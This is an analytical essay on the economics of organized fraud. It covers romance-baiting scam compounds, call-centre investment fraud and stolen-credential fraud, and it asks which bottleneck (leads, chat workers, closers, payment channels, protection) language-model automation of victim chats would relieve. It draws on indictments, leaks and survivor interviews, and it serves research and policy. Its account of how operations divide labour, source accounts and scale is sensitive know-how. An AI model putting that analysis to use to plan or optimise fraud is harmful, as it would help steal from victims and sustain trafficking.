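# Which Bottlenecks Limit Organized Fraud, and What Automation Would Relieve

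## How organized fraud works and how to tell which step limits it

Organized fraud is theft by deception, run as a business. A group finds strangers with savings, wins their trust, persuades them to send money and moves the proceeds to where it can spend them. Different workers do each job. In Southeast Asia, many of these workers live in scam compounds, guarded sites where fraud companies house and work their staff, many of them trafficked. In Tbilisi, Kyiv and Sofia, they commute to ordinary offices. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work estimating that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years.

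Large language models, the software behind chatbots, make it cheaper for fraud gangs to talk to victims. Whether this leads to more theft depends on what was limiting theft. If a gang already has more willing victims than it can collect money from, the software mainly cuts its wage bill. If the gang is short of chat workers, the software could increase the total stolen.

### From first message to laundered money

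Romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, is fraud that builds trust over weeks of messages and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025, divide it into Hook (first contact), Line (trust-building) and Sinker (taking the money). The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025), an indictment of the chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, describes one such operation in detail. Its contents are prosecutors' allegations.

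The chain starts with leads, which are possible victims' contact details or people who have answered a first approach. Prosecutors allege that around 2018 a Prince Group associate helped buy millions of phone numbers and account passwords from an illicit online market. The company also needed accounts to send messages from. Chen kept documents on two "phone farms" in which 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts, about 60 to a phone.

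Chat workers come next. At the group's Jinbei compound, workers whom prosecutors call Introducers wrote to strangers on messaging apps and claimed to have made money in currency or cryptocurrency markets. According to interviews that Gressel and colleagues collected, workers in this role use the first few conversations to learn the stranger's age, job, family and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. If it does, the worker befriends the stranger through daily messages for weeks or months.

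Once the victim trusts the worker, a more senior worker called a closer takes over and extracts the money. Insiders across all 145 interviews described this handover. In the Jinbei scheme, the closers posed as account managers. They gave the victim a profile on a trading platform, showed invented profits, allowed small withdrawals, and demanded taxes and fees whenever the victim requested a large one. The platform itself is cheap. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy sold for a little over $200.

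The scheme then needed bank accounts to receive the victims' money. A local network had opened accounts in New York in the names of shell companies in Brooklyn and Queens, and the account managers gave victims the details. Between May 2021 and August 2022 these accounts took in more than $18 million from over 250 people, or roughly $70,000 each. This is authorized payment fraud, because the victims were deceived into sending the money themselves, so a bank sees only a transfer that its customer wants to make.

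Bank accounts of this kind are a separate input, and fraudsters use many of them. In another New York case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a network of more than a dozen people opened 140 accounts for about 45 shell companies to launder at least $43 million. That is about $300,000 per account, roughly the combined losses of four or five victims on the scale of the Jinbei scheme. This comparison is only a rough guide because the figures come from different cases.

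A company in Cambodia can't use money in a Brooklyn account until it cashes out, which means turning a victim's payment into money the fraudsters can spend and keep. Prince Group did this through further accounts and professional launderers, who received stolen funds and passed them back in cleaner form. The operation also needed protection from the police. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that executives bribed officials for warning of raids, and that Chen kept a ledger of hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements for bribes and luxury purchases. Smaller companies may get protection with their lease. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, site managers arranged it with local authorities and provided it to several tenants, along with offices, food and beds.

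### Fraud by telephone and fraud by password

In call-centre investment fraud, the victim makes first contact by answering an online advert and leaving a phone number. Much of what outsiders know about this fraud comes from Scam Empire, a 1.9-terabyte leak of files from two groups of call centres in Israel, Eastern Europe and Georgia. The two groups took at least $275 million from at least 32,000 people, according to the *Scam Empire FAQ* by Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics foundation. That is about $8,600 per person, an eighth of the average loss in the Jinbei scheme.

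Call centres also divide the work at a different point than compounds do. In the call centres that Qurium's *The Milking* reconstructs from the leak, a junior "conversion agent" rings the lead back within a day and helps with a first deposit of about $250. One in 14 registered leads makes this deposit. A "retention agent", who acts as the closer, takes over the next day and may keep calling the victim for six months or more. The closer therefore does nearly all the befriending, whereas in a compound the junior spends weeks building trust and the closer steps in at the end. A shortage of closers should thus hurt a call centre sooner than a compound.

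Staff and premises differ too. *Scammers' Paradise?* (2026), a survey of eight countries by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), found call centres that pay regular salaries with perks and move easily between countries. Salaried workers can quit, and in Ukraine many recruits do once they see that the promised bonuses are hard to reach, although bosses make it much harder for the successful ones to leave.

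Stolen-credential fraud needs very little conversation. The criminal gets a password or card number through a deceptive message or malicious software, or buys it, and then makes the payment without the victim's knowledge. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes the obstacles for a newcomer, who must find an honest seller in a community full of cheats, pay for expensive tools, get them to work, and then cash out. In this kind of fraud, the bank's security systems are designed to detect intruders, and the thief needs somewhere to send the money fast. This is often the account of a money mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on, knowingly or not. Software that chats well could improve the deceptive message but would not help with the other steps.

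### The step that binds

Suppose an operation needs four inputs and measures each in the same unit, the number of prospects it could serve in a month if everything else were plentiful. Its leads would supply 500 prospects. Its chat staff can handle 150, its closers 240, and its payment channels can take the money from 250. Every prospect needs all four, so

output = min(capacity of each step) = min(500, 150, 240, 250) = 150.

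Chat staff are the binding constraint, meaning that their capacity limits total output and expanding any other step alone would not increase it. Suppose the operation now expands one input after another.

| Change | Leads | Chat staff | Closers | Payment channels | Output | Binding step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 150 | 240 | 250 | 150 | Chat staff |
| Double chat staff | 500 | 300 | 240 | 250 | 240 | Closers |
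| Double chat staff again | 500 | 600 | 240 | 250 | 240 | Closers |
| Then double closers | 500 | 600 | 480 | 250 | 250 | Payment channels |
| Then double payment channels | 500 | 600 | 480 | 500 | 480 | Closers |

Doubling the chat staff raises output by only 60%, because the closers can handle no more than 240 prospects. Doubling the chat staff again adds nothing. Doubling the closers after that adds just ten prospects, because the payment channels then reach their limit.

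The shadow price of an input is the extra income an operation would gain from one more unit of it. If each prospect served brings in $1,000 on average, one more unit of chat capacity is worth $1,000 at the starting point and nothing once chat capacity has passed 240. After that, cheaper chat can still save the operation money by letting it serve the same 240 prospects with a smaller payroll, but its victims would lose as much as before.

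Steps in a real operation are harder to measure in the same unit, because people drop out between them. If one lead in 14 makes a deposit, a retention team with room for 70 new depositors a month reaches capacity at 980 leads. If better conversation at the chat stage persuaded one lead in seven, the same team would be full after 490 leads, so its monthly capacity measured in leads would halve.

Development economists also look for binding constraints. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) explains how to search for what holds back a country's growth, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani) applies the approach to schooling. Ghana expanded its schools greatly after 1970 but its income per head stagnated, while Thailand expanded them less and its economy boomed. A few countries can't prove much, but they fit the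 paper's general point that more of a useful input need not raise output, and that nobody can judge one input without comparing it with the others. Growth economists use "most binding" for the constraint whose removal promises the largest gain. This is looser than the min rule and probably fits whole industries better, because different firms run short of different things.

A well-managed gang that could buy every input freely would not leave closers idle for long. It would hire chat staff until the capacities roughly matched, and then every step would limit output at about the same level. Over a year or two, the limit on a well-managed gang is the input it finds hardest to get more of, which may not be the one it is short of this month.

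### Why a large share of the payroll proves little

Chat workers make up most of the staff in a compound (87% in one division that Gressel and colleagues mapped), but that doesn't show that they limit the operation. Hiring more of them raises their share of the headcount and also makes them less scarce. In the third row of the table, the operation has four times the chat staff it started with. They form a far larger share of the headcount than before, but 360 of their 600 units of capacity are unused.

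A step's small share of spending also doesn't show whether it limits the fraud. The fraud cannot run without a fake trading platform, but the platform isn't a bottleneck because another copy costs only $200. A cooperative bank official would also be a small expense, but might be impossible to replace.

Cost shares are informative under certain conditions. If inputs substitute smoothly for one another, and a firm buys each at the market price until the last unit adds only as much revenue as it costs, then an input's share of total cost roughly equals the percentage gain in output from using one percent more of it. A scam compound is far from meeting these conditions. A captive worker costs it food, guards and a payment to a trafficker, and no labour market sets the total.

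The min rule is less strict when one input can substitute for another. In the second row of the table, chat capacity is 300 and closing capacity is 240. Suppose the gang can retrain chat staff as closers, losing two units of chat capacity for each unit of closing capacity gained. Moving 20 units out of chat leaves 280 for chat and 250 for closing. Output rises to 250, the limit set by the payment channels, so doubling the chat staff ends up raising output by 67% instead of 60%. Call centres already do something similar. Qurium found senior staff listening in on new retention agents' calls and dictating what to say, which spreads scarce skill over more victims. Better leads can also replace some chat hours, because workers waste less time on people with no money.

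Gangs can also buy what they cannot make themselves. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of online anonymous markets, examines which parts of cybercrime are sold by specialists as ready-made services. When a step has a working market, a gang can expand that step as fast as it can pay, so steps without one are likely to limit the fraud for longer.

### Three tests

Outsiders can't measure a fraud company's capacities directly, so the evidence has to be indirect. One clue is the price fraudsters pay for an input, because an operation that is short of something should be willing to pay well above what an honest business pays for it. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the outside firms serving the Scam Empire call centres got a cut of the profits. The call centres also needed payment providers, the firms that accept card and bank payments on a merchant's behalf. According to amaBhungane,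 a South African investigative outlet, finding these providers was "a perennial concern" that had its own chat groups. The same operations bought leads from marketers, and Qurium (2025) traced at least $11 million in payments for those leads in a single year.

High prices have other explanations, though. Payment providers also charge more when they risk prosecution or have few competitors. If a gang can get as much payment capacity as it wants at a fixed percentage, the fee works like a tax and does not cap the number of victims. A price that rises as gangs try to expand would indicate a bottleneck, but detecting the rise takes more than one figure. The test also fails for things that have no market price, such as the labor of captive workers and trust between criminals.

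Unused inputs are a second clue, since they can't be what limits the operation. Work piles up before a bottleneck, while later stages wait for it. Gressel and colleagues report that compound workers drop poor or sceptical contacts early to save their effort for better ones, which suggests that the workers have more contacts than time to pursue them. The call centres in the leak constantly needed new recruits and employed people to reassign leads among agents and check that no victim was neglected, which also fits a shortage of callers rather than of people to call.

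They also fit a business whose leads are mostly worthless. Discarded contacts may be people with no savings, so good leads could be scarce even while bad ones pile up. Some spare capacity is also deliberate, since a gang that expects banks to close its accounts has reason to keep extra ones. And an outsider will seldom see a coerced worker idle, because a manager with a quota can always assign another batch of strangers to message.

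The most direct evidence comes from cases where police, banks or legislators cut an input and we can see whether total fraud falls. In the example, losing a fifth of the closers changes nothing, because the rest can still handle 192 and the chat staff supply only 150. Losing a fifth of the chat staff cuts output by a fifth. Removing an input entirely is less informative, because output would fall to zero with no closers even though closers were never scarce. Total removal shows that an input is necessary, which is much weaker evidence than showing that it limits output. Qurium's remark that the call centres would have no victims to call without their marketers implies only that marketers are necessary. Cutting an input also doesn't show how much fraud would grow if the input expanded. In the example, halving the chat staff halves output, but doubling them adds only 60%.

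Fraudsters also adapt. In 2017 Israel banned the overseas sale of binary options, bets on asset prices that had become a vehicle for fraud. GI-TOC traces one group that closed its Israeli arm that year and opened call centres in Moldova and Armenia the next. The group could evidently replace its home base, but it had opened an office in Tbilisi in 2016, before the ban, so part of the move may have had other causes. The effect of enforcement is also hard to measure. Ukraine had an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 call centres at the peak in mid-2023, and a crackdown then reduced the number, but closures are a poor measure of the money stolen if the staff and lead lists moved to the surviving centres.

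These tests have different enough weaknesses that agreement among them is stronger evidence than any single result. If an input is expensive and never idle, and losing part of it leads to a lasting fall in fraud, then that input very probably limits how much fraud takes place.

### Fraud as a start-up

The min rule describes an operation at one moment, but the limits change as a fraud grows. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) examine this growth by treating cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. For each crime, they ask what preconditions it needs, what barriers newcomers face, how it can scale up, which bottlenecks slow its growth, why defenders fail to stop it, and when the market saturates. They built the framework on case studies of several kinds of cybercrime, partly to predict which new ones will become serious.

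Georgia's call centres fit the early stages well. The preconditions were in place, as the share of Georgians online rose from 26.9% in 2010 to 72.5% in 2020, and formal barriers were low, as an entrepreneur there can register a company in a day. The call centres scaled by copying. Qurium found their manuals and training so uniform that they resembled a franchise, and *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network* (Farran and Lozovsky, 2025) linked 81 supposedly rival brokers to one operation. Finding new people whom the bosses can trust is harder than creating a new brand, which costs little.

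Trust is a bottleneck that is easy to leave off a list of inputs. In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus draws on almost 250 interviews in 20 countries to examine how large numbers of criminals work together when they cannot go to court. Reputation and private enforcement help, but imperfectly. The Prince Group indictment includes an alleged exchange about a finance employee who had fled with company funds, a risk for anyone who lets others handle stolen money. Collier and colleagues identify tedium as another bottleneck. The people who kept illicit online services running did dull maintenance work, burned out and shut the services down. Those were mainly technical services, such as attacks for hire that knock websites offline. Resignations are less of a threat to a compound that can lock workers in, but a call centre's technical contractors can still quit.

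GI-TOC found no police cooperation between Russia and Ukraine, and it found that corrupt officials played a key role in Georgia's scam centres. Active enforcement seems to redirect fraud more than it stops it. The call centres in the leak treated citizens of the United States, Israel, Germany and Russia as off limits, probably for fear of lawsuits in the first three cases. GI-TOC doubts, however, that call centres follow such rules when the money is good. So far, saturation is visible only in individual victims. Some call centres ran a "recovery department" that contacted victims again and offered to retrieve their losses, but it earned little because those people had no money left and had grown wary.

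One bottleneck in the framework is that criminals cannot raise outside capital, so they have to fund growth from profits. A post by its authors on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security researchers' blog, compares this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". If that is right, automating chat work might help a gang grow, since it could spend the savings on closers or bank accounts. That seems plausible for a new call centre with rent to pay. It is less plausible for the largest operations, since prosecutors allege that by about 2020 Chen personally held the keys to some 127,271 bitcoin. A company with reserves like that could already afford more closers and accounts, so if it lacked them, saving money on chat workers would not have supplied them.

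## How fraud organizations recruit and hold workers

Evidence from prices and police raids suggests that fraud companies can replace ordinary chat workers fairly easily. If they couldn't find enough of these workers, software that chats would relieve a shortage. The violence in the compounds seems to suggest such a shortage, because an employer with plenty of applicants shouldn't need to lock anyone in, but coercion also saves wages and brings in ransoms.

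### From job offer to locked gate

Most recruits think they are taking a normal job. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), draws on interviews with 19 survivors, accounts from about 45 others, and interviews with police, academics and aid groups. Recruiters had offered the survivors work in restaurants, sales, programming or translation. Some applicants went through several interviews and a typing test by video call. Experts told OHCHR that recruiters had learned to promise believable salaries because very high ones made people suspicious.

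Recruiters rely heavily on personal ties. Of the 19 survivors, 37% knew and trusted the person who recruited them, and another 37% first heard about the job from someone they trusted. In a separate study of 62 survivors, 79% got the job through acquaintances. Some of these go-betweens believed the offer was real, but others knew it was not. One man's roommate in Dubai recruited him, and one woman's sister recruited her. Managers also pay captives to bring in more people. One survivor heard that he could earn $300 to $500 per recruit, and another heard managers announce up to $2,000 at morning assemblies.

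Recruiters then press people to leave quickly and often arrange the flight and a tourist visa. Some charge for this, and one family mortgaged its farm and took out a bank loan to pay a recruiter $3,000. Several survivors said someone met them at the airport before passport control and walked them through it.

At the compound, managers usually take newcomers' passports, and often their phones, before giving them a written contract. One Bangladeshi worker had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to make $200,000 in profit for the company. Most survivors received some wages, but none received the full salary they had been promised. Fines and inflated charges wiped out many workers' pay and left them in debt. A painkiller could cost $50, and an insider told Gressel and colleagues that the company even billed him for "breathing seaside air". Managers enforce the rules with beatings,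 hours in water tanks and days in dark cells. Every survivor OHCHR interviewed had suffered or seen abuse that the office considers torture.

Companies also demand money from workers who want to leave. One survivor had to pay over $3,000, supposedly to cover his recruitment and living costs, and a company asked another for $4,500. Ransom demands to families are much higher. One was for $30,000, and others reportedly reached $100,000. Traffickers made video calls so that relatives could watch workers being tortured. Managers told another worker that he could leave once he had recruited two replacements. Companies also sell workers to one another, sometimes through online marketplaces.

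### How many workers there are

OHCHR puts the workforce at 300,000 or more, from 66 countries. The number of countries comes from the international police organization INTERPOL (2025), which counted the home countries of trafficking victims up to March 2025. For the headcount, OHCHR cites a study by the United States Institute of Peace, USIP (2024), which estimated 120,000 scammers in Myanmar, 100,000 in Cambodia and 85,000 in Laos, or 305,000 in total.

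The figures for Myanmar and Cambodia came from the UN. According to The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2023), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote that at least this many people "may be held" and forced to commit fraud. USIP counted them as scammers, and OHCHR then used the resulting total as an estimate of the whole workforce, both captive and willing. Because the original figures estimated only captives, the true total could be well above 300,000 if many workers are willing.

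USIP itself estimated that Laos has 85,000 fraud workers, mostly from the official population of one special economic zone. Of the zone's 120,000 residents, 74,000 came from China and Myanmar, and USIP thought it highly probable that most of these worked in scams or casinos. Even if all 74,000 worked in fraud, another 11,000 workers would have to come from other nationalities or other parts of the country. The estimate looks high given that evidence, although USIP calls it conservative.

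Estimates of the industry's income can't be used to check the headcount. USAGM's *Southeast Asia scam centers swindle billions* gives USIP's income estimates as $39 billion a year for the three countries and $63.9 billion worldwide. USIP put the number of scammers worldwide at 500,000. Both income estimates work out to about $128,000 per worker, which suggests that someone multiplied the headcounts by a single assumed figure. If so, any error in the headcount carries over to the income estimate.

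Another widely repeated figure, 74%, describes the destinations of trafficking victims in police notices. INTERPOL's *Crime Trend Update* (2025) took it from notices issued between 2021 and 2025, mostly requests to find and arrest suspects, so it depends partly on which cases police chose to pursue. OHCHR cites INTERPOL but presents the figure as the share of all scam compounds that satellite images and reports from the ground place in the Mekong region.

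Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown* (2026) repeats the estimate of 100,000 workers in Cambodia and gives some firmer counts from the crackdown. China had repatriated more than 20,000 people linked to scam centres by June, 12,940 Indonesians had asked their embassy for help getting home, and one Vietnamese border province had received more than 1,700 former workers. These add up to about 34,600 people, a third of the estimate. The counts cover different periods and may include people who never worked in fraud, but they make the estimate plausible. The early workforce was mostly Chinese-speaking, but INTERPOL has since found victims from South America, Western Europe and East Africa.

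No reliable figure exists for the share of workers who come willingly. OHCHR believes that recruiters deceived most of them about the work, the conditions or both, but it chose its interviewees because they were victims, so its sample can't show the proportion. Official screening identifies far fewer victims. Between September 2022 and December 2024, 6,364 people were removed from the Golden Triangle zone in Laos, and the authorities recognized only 25 of them (0.4%) as trafficking victims. The low figure mainly reflects how little screening took place.

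The two groups also overlap. One man from Myanmar was unemployed and in hiding after joining the protest movement there. He accepted a job in the compound town of Shwe Kokko even after he learned it involved scamming, because he saw no other option. People who arrive knowing about the fraud seldom expect captivity and violence, and companies have refused to let some workers leave even after they completed their contracts.

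### Fraud work without captivity

Many fraud groups do not hold their workers captive. Fraud call centres in Tbilisi and Kyiv pay salaries and bonuses. In Nigeria and Ghana, many online fraudsters, known locally as Yahoo Boys, learn from friends or an older fraudster and keep a share of what they steal, which gives them a reason to work even when no one is guarding them. They also live in their own country, where they can leave and go home. Captivity is far easier to enforce in a Myanmar compound, where the workers are foreigners without passports and an armed group controls the land.

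Africa also has captive fraud workers. In early 2024, an INTERPOL operation led police to a centre in Namibia that had forced 88 young people to commit fraud. INTERPOL now sees West Africa as a possible new hub for centres that use trafficked labour.

Southeast Asian companies also offer high pay for some jobs. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes a Telegram advert from late October for a "model" to work night shifts in Pakistan at $4,000 to $5,000 a month. One month's pay would be nearly three times Pakistan's annual income per head. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has reviewed thousands of such adverts, says they look like recruitment for video calls in romance scams. Because the industry recruits through false job offers, an advertised salary is weak evidence of actual pay. High pay would still make sense for this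 work, since a frightened captive is unlikely to charm victims on a video call.

### Does coercion mean that workers are scarce?

Economic historians have debated a similar question for decades, whether a shortage of workers leads to more coercion. Evsey Domar proposed in 1970 that the Black Death led to harsher serfdom in eastern Europe because landowners who had lost much of their workforce had more reason to keep the survivors from leaving. Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that western Europe lost a comparable share of its people, yet coercion declined there. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of plague and serfdom in the Baltics, describes a later model that reconciles the two. In that model, landlords found it harder to hold peasants by force where towns offered them a decent living.

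That model comes from Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*. An employer can spend money on force, which makes it worse for a worker to refuse the job. In simplified form, the worker accepts if

expected pay − cost of effort ≥ u − g,

where u is the value of the worker's best alternative and g is the amount by which the employer's force reduces it. Suppose the alternative is worth $400 a month and the effort feels like a loss of $100. An employer who uses no force must pay $500. If threats and locked gates make refusal $350 worse, $150 is enough. Force is then worthwhile if it costs less than $350 per worker per month.

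A shortage of workers can increase or reduce the use of force. When workers are few, what each one produces tends to sell for more, so the employer gains more from using force to extract extra effort. But other employers also compete for scarce workers, which raises u, the value of workers' alternatives. Workers with good alternatives are harder to motivate, so the employer asks for less effort and has less use for force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a fall in the labour supply increases coercion if, and only if, it raises the price of output by more than it raises u.

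Scam compounds probably meet this condition. Even 300,000 people are a tiny share of the labour markets of 66 countries, so a shortage in the compounds would hardly raise wages in Dhaka or Nairobi. But it could easily raise what each remaining worker earns for the company, since fewer fraudsters would be competing for the same victims. A real shortage should therefore make compounds more coercive.

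However, a company's use of coercion doesn't show that it can't get enough workers, captive or willing, because workers' poor alternatives are enough to make coercion profitable. Of the survivors in OHCHR's data, 47% had no job or only part-time work when recruiters found them. Those who get out of a compound often face detention, immigration fines and debt. In the example above, force is profitable whenever it costs less than the wages it saves, no matter how many people apply. Coercion therefore suggests only that a captive costs the company less than a willing worker.

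Fraud organizations probably hold workers captive mainly to save on wages. In interviews from late 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a language model. The theory also predicts more coercion in jobs that don't require workers to invest in skills specific to one employer. Chat work in scam compounds fits this well, since newcomers get a script and standard training.

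Ransom gives companies a second income from the same person. A $30,000 ransom is 15 times the highest referral bonus. Ransom income might explain why recruiters, who once looked for educated people with several languages, now also take people who, as one expert told OHCHR, "don't even know how to use a phone". But a shortage of good recruits could also force companies to lower their standards.

Captivity also protects secrets. Workers who can't leave can't easily talk to the police, and compounds restrict contact between departments and even between floors. But secrecy probably isn't the main reason for captivity, because companies release workers who know the operation in exchange for a few thousand dollars.

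### Prices, wages and guards

If companies were limited mainly by a shortage of chat workers, they would pay a lot to recruit one more, but the referral bonuses look small. Even the $2,000 bonus is only 1% of the $200,000 that the Bangladeshi worker's contract required him to bring in. That target was surely unrealistic, since missed targets are one way companies put workers in debt. But suppose a typical worker brings in a tenth of it, or $20,000 over 18 months. A company that could recruit such workers for $2,000 each and hold them cheaply would keep adding them until it ran short of something else, such as good leads, closers or bank accounts.

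The bonuses probably understate the cost of a recruit. Managers offered them to captives, who had little power to bargain, and the company may also have to pay for flights, brokers and officials' help. The exit bills of $3,000 and $4,500 are a better guide to the total, though they overstate it.

These bills also suggest how much companies want to keep their workers. A company that frees someone for $3,000 either expects to gain less than that from the person's remaining months or can find a replacement for less. Either way, it isn't desperate for labour. But two bills are thin evidence, and the company may have been glad to lose those particular workers. The company that required one man to find two replacements seems to have wanted more staff, although it evidently thought a captive with a phone could recruit them.

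Guards and housing are harder to price. Companies on the same site share much of the cost, and they recover some of their spending by overcharging workers for medicine and amenities. A wall and a gatehouse cost little per person when they enclose thousands of people, so captivity should be cheapest per worker in the largest compounds. In an apartment with ten workers, even one guard per shift is a serious expense. Small operations still hold people captive. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) describes control over workers as the defining feature of sites of every size, including apartments and hotels.

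### What happened after the raids

Raids show how easily companies replace the workers they lose. In February 2025, about 7,000 people left scam sites along the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks, including at least one man from KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar's Myawaddy township. When the authorities moved against KK Park that October, more than 1,000 people reportedly got out in one day. So the compound had either refilled within eight months or kept much of its staff in February. OHCHR cites observers who say sites promptly reopen or relocate after raids and quickly find new recruits, but gives no figures for how long this takes.

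Since then, fraud companies in Myawaddy have mostly moved a short distance. The Thai news site Prachatai reported in June, in *ทุบตึกเคเคปาร์ค-ชเวก๊กโก่ แต่สแกมเมอร์ไม่ได้หายไปไหน!* (2026), that the scammers had not gone away despite the demolition of buildings at KK Park and Shwe Kokko. Companies that an armed group drove out of one village put up new buildings in another, some within about a month, according to Karen News' *Telecom scam networks in Myawaddy Township preparing to resume operations after relocation* (2026). Airstrikes in late July set off another move, according to Burma News International's *Thousands of Foreign Telecom Scam Workers Relocate Amid Junta Airstrikes in Myawaddy*. By September, a militia was escorting operators out of Shwe Kokko every day and renting vehicles at premium rates to do it, Burma News International reported in *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese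 Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*.

These moves are better evidence about premises than about recruitment. Operators in Myawaddy could evidently find land and armed protection again at short notice. In the July move, at least, thousands of workers moved with the companies, so the companies may not have needed new ones.

Cambodia is a better test, because the raids there separated companies from their workers. The government began a year-long crackdown in July 2025 and stepped it up in early 2026, which put tens of thousands of former workers onto the streets. NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026) found thousands of them stranded in Phnom Penh in June. According to the Associated Press, hundreds were still there in November.

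Many of these people knew the work and badly needed money. If a shortage of chat workers had been limiting the surviving companies, they should have competed to hire them. Some may have, though many of the workers would surely have refused to go back, and police pressure made hiring risky. Still, such a large pool of idle, experienced labour suggests that in those months Cambodian companies were short of safe places to operate and had more workers than they could use.

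How far the industry shrank is disputed. In August the government said it had shut more than 700 compounds and was holding over 3,400 suspects of 29 nationalities, according to CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026). Amnesty International had counted only 86 operating compounds in April, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). The state had intervened at 24 of the 86, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). The government and Amnesty almost certainly define a compound differently, and Amnesty's count may have risen partly because its researchers looked harder. Neither count measures how much money was stolen.

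The clearest sign of a labour shortage is that the companies that are rebuilding want experienced workers, whom Le reports operators are recruiting over Telegram. Amnesty saw compounds splintering into smaller operations, some in residential areas. A small group in a rented house has little room to train and guard novices, so it has reason to look for workers who already know the job. Such workers are scarcer than novices and can ask for higher pay. If the industry keeps splintering, the average chat worker will probably cost more than a captive in a large compound did.

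## How the work is divided, supervised and paid for

Chat workers make up most of a scam compound's staff, so automating the chats could replace most of the workforce while leaving the company dependent on a small group of closers. Whether closers limit the fraud depends on how hard they are to find.

The fullest evidence on staffing comes from Gressel and colleagues' interviews with 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. The other 30 were senior people such as team leaders, compound managers and AI specialists, along with smugglers and money launderers, who may never have spoken to a victim. The researchers found interviewees through aid groups, survivor networks and their own contacts, and interviewed only people who were physically safe, so the sample leans towards those who got out.

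### One division in Myanmar

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff, or about 260 people, did Hook and Line work. The other 13%, about 40 people, did everything else, including closing, management, laundering and technology. These figures are based on floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by the company's HR staff.

The paper's abstract applies the 87% figure to "scam labor" in general, but the figure comes from this one way of dividing the work. Other companies may well divide it differently. A company that pays outsiders to launder its money needs fewer senior staff, and one that buys leads from marketers needs fewer people for the Hook stage.

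The figure also counts people without measuring what they cost the company or earn for it. If a senior worker costs ten times as much as a chat worker, the 13% account for 60% of the payroll, and replacing every chat worker would save at most 40% of it. Nobody can divide the stolen money between the two groups either, because both work on each victim.

Closers are only some of the 40 senior staff. An insider from a company of about 100 people said it organized workers into teams of 12. At that size, the Myanmar division's chat workers would fill about 22 teams. If each team had a leader who counted as senior staff, fewer than 20 people would remain to close deals, launder money, manage and run the computers. But some team leaders may also close deals. One worker said a manager took over the account once the victim agreed to invest, while another worker passed accounts to a separate team.

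### A chat worker's day

Training and scripts let companies use people with no experience of sales or fraud. A Malaysian trafficking victim described copying and pasting from scripts and receiving "extensive training" in personality types and in giving fraud victims emotional support. Insiders say training takes weeks. Companies also supply the false identities, and at one company a materials team produced photos to match whatever a worker had told a victim.

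A worker then registers social media accounts under identities bought for $70 to $100 each and writes to strangers. Workers keep dozens of conversations going at once. Teams drop people who are poor or sceptical, who rarely reply, or who never warm to the worker. A worker's capacity depends heavily on how early the team gives up on such prospects.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Laos* records allegations of shifts of up to 17 hours in the Golden Triangle zone. Workers also have quotas, and a speaker on a podcast by AARP, the American association for older people, said that those who miss them face beatings and cattle-prod shocks.

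The chat worker's part ends with the handover to a closer. Gressel and colleagues write that all 145 insiders described this step, but their codebook lists only 127 who did. Either way, the handover appears to be normal practice, and chat workers therefore know little about the theft itself. One said he did not know how the company took the money, because he had transferred the account by then.

### Why senior staff do the closing

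Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff handle closing because the stage is short and a mistake can waste weeks of work. The closer has to improvise, read the victim's mood and answer resistance, while also managing the fake platform and the route the money takes.

Using senior staff as closers makes sense given the sums involved. The average victim in the Jinbei scheme lost about $70,000. If one closer succeeds with half of the victims who reach this stage and a better one succeeds with 60%, then at $70,000 each the better closer brings in an extra $7,000 per victim, which would repay a large bonus. A company would put its best people here even if it had plenty of good ones, so the seniority of closers doesn't show that good closers are scarce.

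Most of the interviewees also did not do the closing themselves. The 115 low-level workers could report that they handed victims over, but they were poorly placed to judge how much skill the next stage required. Managers did the closing, so they had reason to describe it as difficult.

Trust probably matters as much as skill. A closer learns which accounts receive the money and could steal from the company or inform on it. One insider said that supervisors, unlike ordinary workers, could come and go freely. A company can't use confinement to keep someone who has both that freedom and that knowledge, so the person has to want to stay.

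### Are closers scarcer than chat workers?

A division with 260 chat workers and ten closers isn't necessarily short of closers. The number it needs depends on how many victims reach them:

closers needed = victims handed over per week × weeks spent on each ÷ victims handled at once.

Suppose each of the 260 chat workers has 30 conversations open and the average conversation lasts eight weeks. Then 975 conversations end each week. If 1% of them lead to a handover, closers receive about ten new victims a week. A closer who spends four weeks on each victim and handles five at a time can take 1.25 new victims a week, so the division needs eight closers. If better chat doubled the handover rate to 2%, the division would need 16.

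All of these numbers except the 260 are only illustrative, but they show how a division with enough closers today could run short soon after improving its chat. The shortage would last only until the division found or trained more closers.

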